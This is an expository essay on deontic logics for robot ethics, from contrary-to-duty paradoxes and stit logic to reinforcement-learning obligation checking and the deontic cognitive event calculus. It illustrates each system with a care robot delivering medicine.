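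Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, list a weaker form of deontic detachment. From O *b* and O(*t* | *b*), it derives O(*b* ∧ *t*), "the robot ought to bring the medicine and tell her", but not O *t* alone. Factual detachment can then also give O¬*t*. The logic must give up inheritance, which would derive O *t* from O(*b* ∧ *t*).

### Detaching only what is settled

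A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, so that □*p* and O(*q* | *p*) yield O *q*. "Settled" can mean, for instance, that nobody can change *p* any more. Åqvist's systems contain this principle as a theorem, because if *p* is true in every state of the model, the best *p*-states are the best states.

At five past eight the deadline has passed, so the robot's program can rule out the states where the medicine came on time. Two remain, the silent failure and the false announcement, and the silent failure is better. O¬*t* is now true unconditionally, so the robot ought not to make the announcement.

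But O *b* is now false and O¬*b* is true, because the medicine has not come in either remaining state. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that logicians call this loss of violated obligations the drowning problem. A robot that stores only its current obligations would have no record of the missed dose to report to the nurse. It would be safer to run the rules twice, once over the states that were open at seven o'clock, to find what the robot has violated, and once over the states still open, to find what it should do next.

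A missed deadline cannot be undone, but some violations can. Pigozzi and van der Torre contrast killing someone with putting up a forbidden fence, which the owner can still take down. While removal is possible, the rule "if there is a fence, it must be white" should not lead the owner to paint it. A robot that has made a false announcement cannot undo the violation, but it can still go back and tell the resident to ring for a nurse. A designer who treats "she believes the medicine is coming" as a fixed fact would rule out that option.

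Timing causes a further problem, because the robot announces a delivery before making it. Suppose that at ten to eight the lift is out of order and the robot cannot reach the resident's floor. The failure is settled, so the robot should keep quiet. Suppose instead that the lift works, but the robot's planner has scheduled a long visit to somebody else. The robot could still change its plan, so the failure is not settled, and the rules give O *b* and O *t*. If the robot obeys O *t* but keeps to its schedule, the resident waits for medicine that is not coming.

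The answer probably depends on what the program controls. If it controls both the schedule and the speech, it should treat the delivery as undecided and change the schedule. A speech module that cannot change the schedule should treat the planner's decision as fixed and say nothing.

### Ideal and actual obligations

Using two obligation operators also avoids the conflict. If O₁ marks primary duties and O₂ marks duties that arise from violations, the robot can derive O₁ *t* and O₂¬*t* without contradiction. Pigozzi and van der Torre object that whether a duty is primary can depend on the context. Without the rule that the robot must bring the medicine, the rule against false announcements would be primary. Longer chains of repairs would also need O₃, O₄ and so on, whereas a ranking of states only needs more ranks.

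José Carmo and Andrew Jones, whose fullest account dates from 2002, required both conditional rules to have the same form and distinguished between kinds of facts instead. Their logic separates what is fixed in actual circumstances, given what the agents have decided, from what could not have been otherwise even potentially. Under separate rules of detachment, a condition that is actually fixed yields an actual obligation, and one that is fixed even potentially yields an ideal obligation. In the case of the badly planned schedule, the delivery is potentially possible but actually ruled out. The robot has an ideal obligation to bring the medicine and an actual obligation not to announce it, and the two cannot contradict each other because they involve different operators.

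Carmo and Jones also rule out actual obligations to do what is already actually fixed, so the strange obligation O¬*b* at five past eight does not arise. A robot could act on its actual obligations and report the ideal ones it has failed to meet. The designer still has to decide which facts are fixed in which sense, because a robot that counted all its own plans as fixed could escape any actual obligation by planning to violate it.

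### Do not move the vase

In 1984 James Forrester published a harder case, which logicians call the gentle murder. You ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, and you do kill. For a robot that clears tables, the killing can be the moving of a resident's antique vase. Let *v* stand for "the robot moves the vase" and *g* for "the robot moves the vase gently":

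1. O¬*v* (it ought not to move the vase)
2. O(*g* | *v*) (if it moves the vase, it ought to do so gently)
3. □(*g* → *v*) (moving it gently is moving it)
4. *v* (it moves the vase)

Factual detachment gives O *g* from the second and fourth lines. By inheritance and the third line, O *v* follows, so the robot ought to move the vase. This contradicts the first line. The argument does not use deontic detachment, so rejecting it does not remove the contradiction.

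The case also makes factual detachment look wrong in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the mere fact that someone will do something horrible, when they could still avoid it, should not make a slightly less horrible version of the same act obligatory. If a robot's planner chose a route for the arm that would push the vase aside, and the program entered *v* as a fact and detached from it, the planner's choice would become a reason to carry out the plan.

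The four sentences are consistent in Åqvist's systems, and the rules are true if the untouched vase is ranked first, a gentle move second and a rough move last. While the vase is in place, *v* is not settled, and the robot's unconditional obligation is to leave the vase alone, which rules out even a gentle move. Once the gripper has lifted the vase, *v* is settled and the robot ought to be gentle. O *v* is then also true, but only because the vase has moved in every remaining state. A planner that took O *v* as a goal might move the vase again, which is another reason to use derived obligations only for checking plans.

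### What a computer can work out

This is of little use to a robot unless a program can work out which obligations follow from the robot's rules. Searching for a proof from the axioms is a poor method, because the program has to guess which intermediate formulas will help. Ciabattoni and colleagues give E a set of proof rules that make such guesses unnecessary. Each rule breaks a formula into its parts, so the program can work backwards from the formula to be proved. They proved that these rules are enough to derive every theorem of E.

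Their main device is an auxiliary operator, *Bet*. *Bet p* is true in a state if *p* is true in all better states. A best *p*-state is a state where *p* and *Bet* ¬*p* are both true, since no better state is a *p*-state. O(*q* | *p*) then means that *q* is true in every state where *p* and *Bet* ¬*p* are both true. For example, the rule against false announcements means that the robot keeps quiet in every state where it doesn't bring the medicine but does in all better states.

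In a refined version of the rules, the search always ends. If it finds no proof, the program can build a counter-model from the failed attempt. For the gentle murder, the counter-model has two states, one with a gentle killing and a better one with no killing, which shows that the four sentences are consistent. Another search drops the rule against killing and tests whether the remaining sentences imply an obligation to kill. Its counter-model has the same two states, but neither is ranked above the other. Since one of the best states contains no killing, the obligation does not follow. In the care home, such a counter-model could show a designer why the robot lacks an obligation she expected, as the tied ranking did for the broken loudspeaker.

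Ciabattoni and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a formula of E is valid is in co-NP, which means that every invalid formula has a counter-model small enough for a computer to check quickly. Rozplokhas proved the same for all four systems and showed that the problem is exactly as hard as for ordinary propositional logic. This had been an open question for F, where the best earlier bound was exponentially worse. As far as anyone knows, the search for a counter-model may still take exponential time in the worst case.

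Rozplokhas's proof also yields a practical method. It turns the search for a counter-model into a propositional formula, which is given to a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that make a formula true. To check whether the three original rules imply O(*b* | ¬*t*) in G, the construction needs at most ten states. One hundred variables record which states are at least as good as which, and ten more per subformula record the states where it is true. This is a very small problem for a modern solver.

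These results cover only propositional formulas, which cannot express "every resident". *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) translates E into higher-order logic, a much richer language for which general theorem provers exist. The paper reports a proof that the translation is faithful, along with tests on standard contrary-to-duty examples, and the translation extends to rules with quantifiers. However, no program is guaranteed to answer every question in higher-order logic. For a home with a fixed list of residents, designers could instead write out each rule once per resident and keep the guarantee of an answer, though the formulas would be longer.

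## How can a logic say that this robot must act?

The formula O *b* does not mention the robot, so it does not specify who must make the delivery. In 1988 the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed a family of logics whose formulas name the agent. Their operator "sees to it that", or stit, ties an outcome to an agent's choice, so [*r* stit: *q*] means "the robot *r* sees to it that *q*". John Horty built a theory of obligation on this operator in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*.

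### Choices as sets of histories

Stit logics treat time as a tree that branches towards the future. A point where the tree can branch is a moment, and a complete path through the tree is a history. An agent's action at a moment rules out some of the histories that pass through that moment, so the logic represents a choice as the set of histories that remain possible after the agent makes it.

Suppose the care robot is carrying the medicine towards a narrow corridor, and a porter with a laundry cart is coming the other way. The robot can go, wait or reverse, and the porter can yield or proceed. That makes six histories, to which the designer gives these values:

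| The robot's choice | The cart yields | The cart proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | 0 |
| Wait | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse | 1 | 1 |

A 3 stands for a prompt delivery, a 2 for a short delay, a 1 for a long detour and a 0 for a collision. The action of going is the set of the two histories in its row, because the robot cannot determine what the porter does.

The robot sees to it that *q* if *q* is true in every history in the choice it makes. If it waits, it sees to it that there is no collision, because no history in that choice contains one. If it goes and the porter happens to yield, there is also no collision, but the robot has not seen to that, because the same choice could have ended in a collision.

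This operator is called the Chellas stit, after the logician Brian Chellas. Oddly, if today is Tuesday, it implies that the robot sees to it that today is Tuesday, since that is true in every history still open. Logicians who dislike this use the deliberative stit, which adds the condition that *q* is not already settled.

Stit logics usually assume that any combination of choices by different agents is possible, so the robot cannot take away the porter's option to proceed merely by going. They also usually assume that no agent can choose now between two histories that divide only later.

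### What ought to be and what the robot ought to do

If the ideal states of standard deontic logic are the histories with the highest value, the corridor example has only one ideal state, the history in which the robot goes and the cart yields. In that history the robot sees to it that it goes, so it ought to be that the robot sees to it that it goes.

The Meinong–Chisholm analysis holds that an agent ought to do something exactly when it ought to be the case that the agent does it. On this analysis, the robot ought to go. But this is bad advice, because the good outcome of going also depends on the porter, whom the robot does not control. If the porter proceeds, going is the worst thing the robot could have done.

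Horty's rule compares choices instead of single histories. One choice dominates another if it is at least as good whatever everyone else does, and the reverse does not hold. The robot ought to see to it that *q* if every undominated choice guarantees *q*. This obligation has its own notation, ⊙[*r* stit: *q*].

Waiting dominates reversing because its value is 2 rather than 1 in both columns. Going and waiting do not dominate each other, because going is better if the cart yields and waiting is better if it proceeds. They are the only undominated actions, so the robot ought not to reverse. It ought to go or wait, but it has no obligation to do either one in particular.

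The two kinds of "ought" can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose that waiting is worth 3 when the cart yields, perhaps because the robot loses no time. Waiting then dominates going, so the robot ought to wait. But two histories share the top value of 3, and the robot goes in one of them, so it is not true that it ought to be that the robot waits.

Yuko Murakami proved that this logic of obligation has a complete set of axioms and that a program can decide whether any formula is a theorem, as van Berkel (2023) reports in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*. One axiom in van Berkel's equivalent version is a form of "ought implies can": if the robot ought to see to it that *q*, then some choice open to it guarantees *q*. The logic therefore rules out a robot being obliged to be in two wings at eight o'clock. Shea-Blymyer considers it a flaw that the logic also rules out genuine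 dilemmas.

Horty's conditional obligation handles contrary-to-duty cases. To find what the robot ought to do given *p*, we discard the choices that rule out *p* and compare the rest only on the histories where *p* is true. Shea-Blymyer applies this to the holiday cottage, where having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7. The owner ought to have no fence and, given a fence, ought to have a white one, without contradiction. But, as in Åqvist's systems, whatever is settled is also obligatory. If the fence is already there and nobody can remove it, the owner ought to have a fence and also ought not to, so the formalisation is inconsistent. The same inconsistency arises for a robot that has missed the eight o'clock dose if its rules still include the obligation to deliver it.

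The word "guarantees" causes more trouble for a real robot. The lift may fail on any morning, so no choice guarantees that the medicine arrives, and under this logic the robot has no obligation to see to it that it does. Designers could weaken the outcome to "the robot tries", but then a robot complies even if it tries badly. They could instead put a probability into the outcome, so that the robot ought to see to it that the medicine arrives with probability at least 0.95.

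### When the odds matter

The dominance rule does not use probabilities, so going remains undominated even if the porter almost never yields and waiting is plainly the better choice. An expected-value rule averages the values in each row, weighted by how likely each column is. If the cart proceeds with probability *p*, going is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average and waiting is worth 2. The robot therefore ought to wait if *p* is above 1/3 and go if *p* is below 1/3.

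The difference between the two rules is clearest in the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or in shaft B, and nobody knows which. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft against a flood. If they block the right one, all ten survive, and if they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, nine survive.

Most people think the rescuers should block neither shaft. But given that the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and given that they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Under the dominance rule, it does not follow that the rescuers ought to block one or the other. The rule also does not imply that they ought to leave both shafts open, because none of the three choices dominates another.

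*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents Deontic Action Model Logic (DAML), which gives the expected answer. In DAML, each possible world has a number for how desirable it is, and an action model lists the actions open to an agent and the worlds compatible with each. The agent evaluates an action by averaging the values of the compatible worlds it considers possible, and it ought to perform the action with the highest average. Blocking A and blocking B each average 5, while blocking neither averages 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

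Another of Cignarale's examples is similar to the care home case. A patient can have one of two drugs. The first almost always works, but does nothing for people with a certain allergy, and the second works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice, who gives the drugs, does not know whether the patient has the allergy. Given what she knows, the first drug averages 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first. Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy. The logic can express that Bethany ought to tell Alice, because once Alice knows, Alice ought to give the second drug.

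DAML treats all the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely, so obligations depend on how finely the designer describes the possibilities. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work. With one world where the cart yields and one where it proceeds, going averages 1.5 and the robot ought to wait. If the designer splits the first world into three, according to whether the cart stops, turns left or turns back, going averages 2.25 and the robot ought to go, even though nothing about the porter has changed.

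Ties are also a problem, because when two actions share the highest average, DAML makes each of them obligatory, although the agent cannot do both. Horty's rule would require only what the two actions have in common.

Cignarale gives proofs that the axioms are sound and complete, but one axiom seems to be wrong. An obligation in DAML pairs an action with a formula that must be true after it. If the agent can perform an action and it is not obligatory with φ, the axiom makes it obligatory with "not φ". Blocking shaft A is possible and is not obligatory with a tautology, so the axiom makes it obligatory with a contradiction, which could never be true after the action. Adding the condition that the action has the highest average would repair the axiom.

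### Rules for self-driving cars

The most detailed application of Horty's logic so far concerns traffic. Intel's Mobileye division proposed the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules, which should lead to zero accidents if every car follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated four of the six rules into the dominance logic to see what they imply. They left out the other two as too vague, including the rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

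Even "do not hit someone from behind" has two translations. The car ought to see to it that there is no collision with the car ahead, or it ought to refrain from causing one, which means seeing to it that it does not see to it that they collide. If a collision has become inevitable, the first obligation disappears, while the second still holds and is trivially satisfied. Over a long stretch of ordinary driving, no single choice can guarantee that there will be no collision, so a car would keep violating the first, stricter version without doing anything wrong.

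Translating the rule "right-of-way is given, not taken" can go wrong in a similar way. An obvious translation is that a car ought to see to it that either it does not proceed or everybody has given it the right of way. But if the car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, this obliges it to make everybody else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore chose a weaker version, on which a car without the right of way sees to it that it does not proceed. They added an obligation on the group of cars to give one of its members the right of way, since otherwise traffic would stop. An order that one of two care robots must bring the medicine could also be written as a group obligation, which standard deontic logic cannot express.

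Under RSS, cars also need not wait forever for a perfect gap when they change lanes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated this as a permission not to drive conservatively. In stit logic, a choice either guarantees an outcome or does not, so a car that does not refrain from facilitating an accident between others counts as facilitating it. Under their translation, the permission to drive assertively therefore allows a car to facilitate such an accident, and they concluded that RSS needs refinement. Their conclusion is weakened because they left out the rule about avoiding accidents, which is the one most likely to forbid this. The translation still showed where the English rules leave a decision to the programmer.

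They also asked what happens to an obligation as time passes. In Horty's logic, if the robot ought now to see to it that it is in the lift at the next moment, it does not follow that at the next moment it ought to be in the lift, because after a bad choice something else may be best. It does follow if the robot acts optimally in the meantime.

### Checking obligations by machine

The same paper introduced a model-checking algorithm for the dominance logic. A model checker is a program that takes a finite description of a system's states and the transitions between them, and determines whether a formula is true of that system. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas demonstrated the algorithm on a highway driving controller from the literature.

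The later paper *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) replaced dominance with expected value so that the logic could describe agents that learn from rewards. It also introduced strategic obligations, which depend on a whole policy instead of a single choice. Leaving the charging dock, for example, does not by itself make the medicine likely to arrive, because the robot might turn back. A robot has a strategic obligation to bring about an outcome if following its optimal policy to the end brings it about.

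The checking program works in three steps:

1. It computes the policy that earns the most reward.
2. It deletes every action that this policy would not take.
3. It gives what remains to Storm, a standard tool for checking probabilistic systems, which reports whether the formula is true.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the program on a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. For the seven formulas whose times they listed, checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an old laptop processor. Checking whether any policy of the agent's would ensure the outcome took 47 to 63 seconds. They think checking obligations was faster because deleting actions left fewer than 200,000 transitions.

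Another experiment used a small simulated drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds 70% of the time. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 anywhere else, and the policy with the most reward almost always takes it over a children's playground. The designers want it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. A second algorithm changes the policy step by step, raising the probability of avoiding the playground when it is below the threshold and the expected reward when it is above. The resulting policy stayed close to the threshold with an expected reward of almost 120, compared with 142 for the original policy. Averaging the two aims made the drone avoid the playground almost always, but the reward fell below 110.

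When the agent had to discover the rewards for itself in 24 randomly generated grids, its average probability of compliance rose but levelled out below the 0.75 target. The experiment also tested a shield, which blocks any action that would violate the obligation. An agent that trained with a shield and pursued only reward did not learn to comply, and its probability of compliance without the shield was below 0.2 on average.

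*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead starts from a compliant policy and accepts only changes that keep it compliant. The method provably ends at a policy that no single change of action can improve, but a better policy may exist. In tests on two models with four and six states, it found the best policy for the smaller model but stopped at a worse one for the larger. With some random exploration, it found the best policy for the harder of two rules in at most 42 of 100 runs. These models are far smaller than a care robot would need.

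### Does the logic assume utilitarianism?

Horty's theory, which he called dominance act utilitarianism, derives obligations from the values of outcomes. A designer who thinks that a robot must not deceive a resident, even when deception would have better results, may suspect that the logic rules out her view from the start.

Using the logic's axioms does not commit a prover to any source of obligations. Murakami proved that the logic's theorems stay the same for several different ways of assigning values to histories. Van Berkel shows that the same formulas are satisfiable in models that contain no values, only a set of ideal outcomes for each agent. In their intensive-care proof, which uses Horty's logic, Bringsjord and colleagues graded outcomes with plus and minus signs to avoid suggesting that the grades measure utility.

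The suspicion is better founded when a program computes obligations from numbers. The model checker for learning agents defines an obligation as something that the reward-maximising policy brings about. The drone therefore has no obligation to avoid the playground, because the policy that maximises its reward takes it over the playground. The designers changed the policy but not the reward, so the drone still has no such obligation. The obligation they wanted came from their own judgement, and they used the logic only to write it down.

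The 2025 paper acknowledges this difficulty. It treats the designers' rule as if it came from a second, hidden reward, which the agent maximises before considering the first. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary reward function can reproduce certain rules about behaviour over time, and the paper suggests that the same may be true of the rules it uses. If so, the designers would need a logical criterion to decide which histories get the highest values. The logic is supposed to derive obligations from those values, but designers who had such a criterion would hardly need them.

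The dominance rule uses only the order of the values. If a prompt delivery is worth 10 instead of 3, the order in the corridor stays the same, so the robot's obligations do too. Under the expected-value rule, with a 50% chance that the cart proceeds, the same change raises the average value of going now to 5, and the robot's obligation changes from waiting to going. Designers who use the expected-value rule therefore have to defend the sizes of the numbers, including how many minutes saved are worth a collision.

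Using only two values, one for good histories and one for bad, would avoid most of these arguments about numbers. Van Berkel shows that this causes problems once the language can describe time. If every history after a missed dose counts as equally bad, the rule against false announcements no longer holds once the dose is missed, which is when it should apply.

There are also rules that no shared ranking can capture. In Horty's models, all agents attach the same value to a history. Suppose this value depends only on how many false announcements each of two robots makes, and that an extra one never improves a history. The designer wants neither robot to make one false announcement, even to prevent two by the other. For the first robot, this requires two false announcements by the second to be better than one by the first. For the second robot, it requires two by the first to be better than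 one by the second. These requirements cannot both hold, because together they would make two false announcements by the same robot better than one. The designer must either give each robot its own ranking or give up deriving this rule from values.

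## What is gained by adding knowledge, intention and events?

A robot that tells a resident her medicine is coming, when it is not, is lying if it knows that the lift is out of order, but has made a mistake if it believes its own announcement. Standard deontic logic, Åqvist's systems and Horty's logic cannot distinguish the two cases, because their formulas describe what happens, or what an agent's choice guarantees, but not what the agent believes.

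The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) has operators for knowledge, belief and intention as well as obligation. It belongs to a family of calculi that Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord introduced in 2008 to model the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether someone understands that another person can be wrong about the facts. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) sets out the language and its rules and applies them to the doctrine, a principle about harmful side effects.

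### Events and changeable facts

DCEC is a sorted language, meaning that every term has a type, or sort. The main sorts are agents, moments, events, action types, actions and fluents. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as whether the resident has her medicine. An action type is a kind of act, such as delivering. An action is an event in which a particular agent performs an act of that kind, so action(*r*, *deliver*) is the event of robot *r* delivering.

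The first-order core of DCEC is the event calculus, a set of axioms about how events change fluents. Four predicates do most of the work:

- **happens(*e*, *t*):** event *e* occurs at time *t*.
- **initiates(*e*, *f*, *t*):** if *e* occurs at *t*, it starts the fluent *f*.
- **terminates(*e*, *f*, *t*):** if *e* occurs at *t*, it ends *f*.
- **Holds(*f*, *t*):** *f* is true at *t*.

A fluent that has started continues until some event ends it. If the robot delivers the medicine at eight and no known event takes it away, a reasoner can conclude that the resident still has it at nine. This conclusion assumes that nothing else relevant happened, so the reasoner has to withdraw it if a nurse later records that she removed the medicine at half past eight.

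### The operators

The remaining operators take whole formulas as arguments, so one can appear inside another.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Perceives(*a*, *t*, φ) | Agent *a* perceives at time *t* that φ |
| K(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* knows at *t* that φ |
| B(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* believes at *t* that φ |
| C(*t*, φ) | φ is common knowledge at *t*: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on |
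| S(*a*, *c*, *t*, φ) | *a* tells *c* at *t* that φ |
| D(*a*, *t*, Holds(*f*, *t*′)) | *a* desires at *t* that the fluent *f* be true at *t*′ |
| I(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* intends at *t* that φ |
| O(*a*, *t*, σ, φ) | In situation σ, *a* is under an obligation at *t* that φ |

In the formula for obligation, φ must describe an agent performing, or not performing, an action at a stated time. The formula therefore names the agent and separates the time when the obligation holds from the time of the act, while O *b* can do neither. Because the language has quantifiers, a designer can also write a single rule that covers every resident.

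Let *b* now abbreviate happens(action(*r*, *deliver*), 8:00). The robot lies to the resident *h* at 7:50 if S(*r*, *h*, 7:50, *b*) and B(*r*, 7:50, ¬*b*) are both true. If it makes an honest mistake, S(*r*, *h*, 7:50, *b*) is still true, but B(*r*, 7:50, *b*) is true instead of B(*r*, 7:50, ¬*b*).

### The owner of the knife

It would be simpler to treat "knows" as an ordinary predicate, on a par with "is taller than". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a short proof that this leads to contradictions. A detective *a* knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife. Moe owns it, but the detective has not found that out:

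1. K(*a*, Killer(owner(*knife*))) (premise)
2. ¬K(*a*, Killer(*Moe*)) (premise)
3. *Moe* = owner(*knife*) (premise)
4. K(*a*, Killer(*Moe*)) (from 1 and 3)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, although all three premises could easily be true. The mistake is in line 4. First-order logic lets a reasoner replace a term with any other term for the same thing, but what somebody knows can depend on which description they have. Logicians call a context where this replacement fails *intensional*, with an *s*. Intention, belief and desire also create such contexts.

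DCEC blocks the replacement inside its operators. The group's theorem prover does this by treating each modal formula as a single unanalysed letter whenever it reasons in first-order logic. The detective can still reach the conclusion if he also knows that Moe owns the knife. The same restriction prevents an error in the care home. Suppose a robot knows only that the resident in room 4 is allergic to penicillin, and Mrs B has just moved into room 4. A program that substituted her name would credit the robot with knowing that Mrs B is allergic, which it does not know.

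### From a believed duty to an intention

Six of DCEC's rules matter most for the medicine case. They follow the 2017 paper, except that the rule about carrying out intentions has the form that Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, gave it:

- **Reasoning rule:** if an agent knows some premises and they prove φ, it knows φ from then on. The same holds for belief.
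- **Perception rule:** an agent knows what it perceives and believes what it knows.
- **Truth rule:** from K(*a*, *t*, φ), infer φ.
- **Speech rule:** from S(*a*, *c*, *t*, φ), infer B(*c*, *t*, B(*a*, *t*, φ)).
- **Intention rule:** from B(*a*, *t*, σ), B(*a*, *t*, O(*a*, *t*, σ, φ)) and O(*a*, *t*, σ, φ), infer K(*a*, *t*, I(*a*, *t*, φ)).
- **Execution rule:** from I(*a*, *t*, φ), infer Perceives(*a*, *t*′, φ) for any later time *t*′.

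Under the speech rule, when the robot announces the medicine, the resident comes to believe only that the robot believes it is coming. The designer has to add a premise about trust, B(*h*, 7:50, B(*r*, 7:50, *b*) → *b*), before the reasoning rule can derive that she believes it herself. A false announcement therefore misleads her only if she trusts the robot.

The intention rule connects ethics to action. An agent forms the intention to do a duty if it believes it is in situation σ, believes it has that duty in σ, and actually has the duty. The last condition stops an agent from acting on duties it wrongly believes it has. In a working robot, though, the premises about the real duty and the believed duty will probably come from the same database, so the condition gives little protection against a wrong entry.

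### The undelivered medicine in DCEC

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that their two-place O, with one place for the situation and one for the duty, blocks the standard contradictions of deontic logic "and beyond". They refer to a published list of paradoxes but do not work through it. The medicine case is a fair test. Let *n* stand for the robot's announcing the delivery at ten to eight, and σ for an ordinary morning:

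1. O(*r*, 7:00, σ, *b*)
2. O(*r*, 7:00, *b*, *n*)
3. O(*r*, 7:00, ¬*b*, ¬*n*)
4. ¬*b*

No contradiction follows from these four lines, because the only rule in the 2017 and 2018 lists that uses an obligation is the intention rule, which also needs beliefs. For the same reason, none of the four lines follows from the others, so the claim is correct on this point.

But a care robot should know its duties. Suppose that it does, and that it knows what sort of morning it is:

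5. B(*r*, 7:00, σ) (premise)
6. B(*r*, 7:00, O(*r*, 7:00, σ, *b*)) (premise)
7. K(*r*, 7:00, I(*r*, 7:00, *b*)) (from 1, 5 and 6, by the intention rule)
8. I(*r*, 7:00, *b*) (truth rule)
9. Perceives(*r*, 7:01, *b*) (execution rule)
10. K(*r*, 7:01, *b*) (perception rule)
11. *b* (truth rule)

Line 11 contradicts line 4. Under the execution rule, a robot that correctly believes it has a duty cannot fail to perform it, and at one minute past seven it already perceives a delivery due at eight. Govindarajulu and colleagues note that the rule does not cover agents who might fail to carry out their intentions. Contrary-to-duty rules are meant for those agents, so a designer who wants to use them has to drop the execution rule.

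It also conflicts with the group's own work on akrasia, or weakness of will. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), reprints a definition with eight conditions. Roughly, an akratic agent believes that it ought to do one thing, does a forbidden thing because it desires to, knows that it cannot do both, and later believes that it should have done its duty. The group thinks that a badly engineered robot could behave like this. But if the intention and execution rules both apply, an agent that recognises its situation and its real duty always does that duty, so only an agent with a mistaken belief about its situation or its duty could be akratic.

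Without the execution rule, the calculus handles the morning much better. At seven, the robot intends to bring the medicine. If it learns at twenty to eight that the lift has failed, it believes ¬*b* and intends not to announce anything. Because beliefs trigger intentions directly, the robot never derives an unconditional obligation to announce or to keep quiet, so the conflict between factual and deontic detachment does not arise.

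For this to work, the designer has to state the rules for every moment from seven to eight, because no rule in DCEC carries an obligation forward from one moment to the next. Beliefs have the opposite problem, since the reasoning rule carries them forward indefinitely. If the robot believed at seven that it would deliver the medicine, and believes at twenty to eight that it won't, it holds both beliefs, and anything follows from the two together. The robot therefore believes both *b* and ¬*b*, and intends both to make the announcement and not to make it. The contradiction that standard deontic logic produced in the robot's obligations now appears in its intentions. Worse, the robot now believes that every condition is met, so a rule such as "if there is a fire, unlock the front door" gives it the intention to unlock the front door even when there is no fire. A practical system therefore needs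 a way to give up old beliefs.

DCEC also avoids Ross's paradox, in which the duty to bring the medicine implies a duty to bring it or burn it, because it has no rule for deriving one obligation from another. A two-place operator alone would not block the inference, since Åqvist's operators also have two places and allow it. The lack of such a rule also prevents a robot with a duty to bring the medicine from deriving a duty to unlock the cabinet. The robot must find that step by planning, from event-calculus axioms about what a delivery requires.

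An older list of rules, reprinted in Bringsjord and Giancola's slides, includes a rule for deriving obligations that the 2017 and 2018 lists leave out. Under this rule, if σ ↔ τ (σ and τ are either both true or both false), any obligation conditional on σ is also conditional on τ. This is harmless if the equivalence has to be a theorem, but the slides do not state that restriction. Without it, any two false conditions are interchangeable. For example, on a morning when there is no fire and the robot brings no medicine, a duty to evacuate the building if there is a fire would imply a duty to evacuate it if the robot brings the medicine.

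### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect is an old principle that allows an action with both good and harmful effects if the agent does not intend the harm, the harm is not the means to the good, and the good outweighs the harm by enough. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted a robot to be able to apply it, partly because most people's choices in experiments on moral dilemmas had fit it. Expressing the doctrine requires nearly everything in DCEC, including events with effects, times, intentions and prohibitions.

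Let Γ be the agent's background knowledge. An agent's action at time *t* complies with the doctrine, up to a time horizon *H*, if it meets four conditions:

- **F1:** the action is not forbidden. Γ does not prove that the agent ought to refrain from it.
- **F2:** its net utility exceeds a threshold γ. For each moment up to *H*, one adds the utilities of the fluents that the action starts and subtracts the utilities of those it ends.
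- **F3:** Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect and does not prove that it intends any bad one.
- **F4:** Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

The formula printed for F1 has an extra negation sign in front of O. Taken literally, it would accept actions the rules forbid and reject actions they explicitly permit. The accompanying text describes the condition as "not forbidden", so the sign is probably a misprint.

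They tested the conditions on two trolley problems. A runaway trolley is heading towards two people on a track, and the agent is obliged to save them. In one version, the agent can throw a switch that diverts the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push that person in front of the trolley, which stops it and kills him. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and γ is 0.5.

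Two deaths are worse than one, so either action gains 1 for each moment counted, which is above the threshold. This requires a generous reading of F2. As written, F2 gives −1 per moment, because nobody is dead when the agent acts, so the action ends no deaths and starts one. The two deaths that the action prevents come from comparing simulations of each scenario with and without the action.

F1 holds in both versions. For F3, the agent's intention comes from the intention rule. The agent knows its situation and believes that it is obligated, so it intends that the two people not die. Nothing proves that it intends the third person's death.

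Only F4 separates throwing the switch from pushing someone. To test whether one effect is a means to another, the reasoner deletes every formula that mentions the people or objects in the first effect and checks whether the second still occurs. Without the formulas about the person on the side track, throwing the switch still saves the other two, so his death is a side effect. Without the formulas about the person who would be pushed, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die, so his death counts as a means and pushing him fails F4.

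This test deletes every formula that mentions the harmed person, not just those that describe the harm, which causes trouble in a care home. Suppose the robot's wheels wake the resident just before it hands over her medicine. Waking her is a minor harm and clearly a side effect. But with every formula that mentions her deleted, the reasoner can no longer derive that she gets the medicine, so the test classifies waking her as a means and the delivery fails F4. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition becomes unintuitive when the good and bad effects involve the same objects. In a care home they nearly always do, because the person the robot disturbs is usually the one it is helping.

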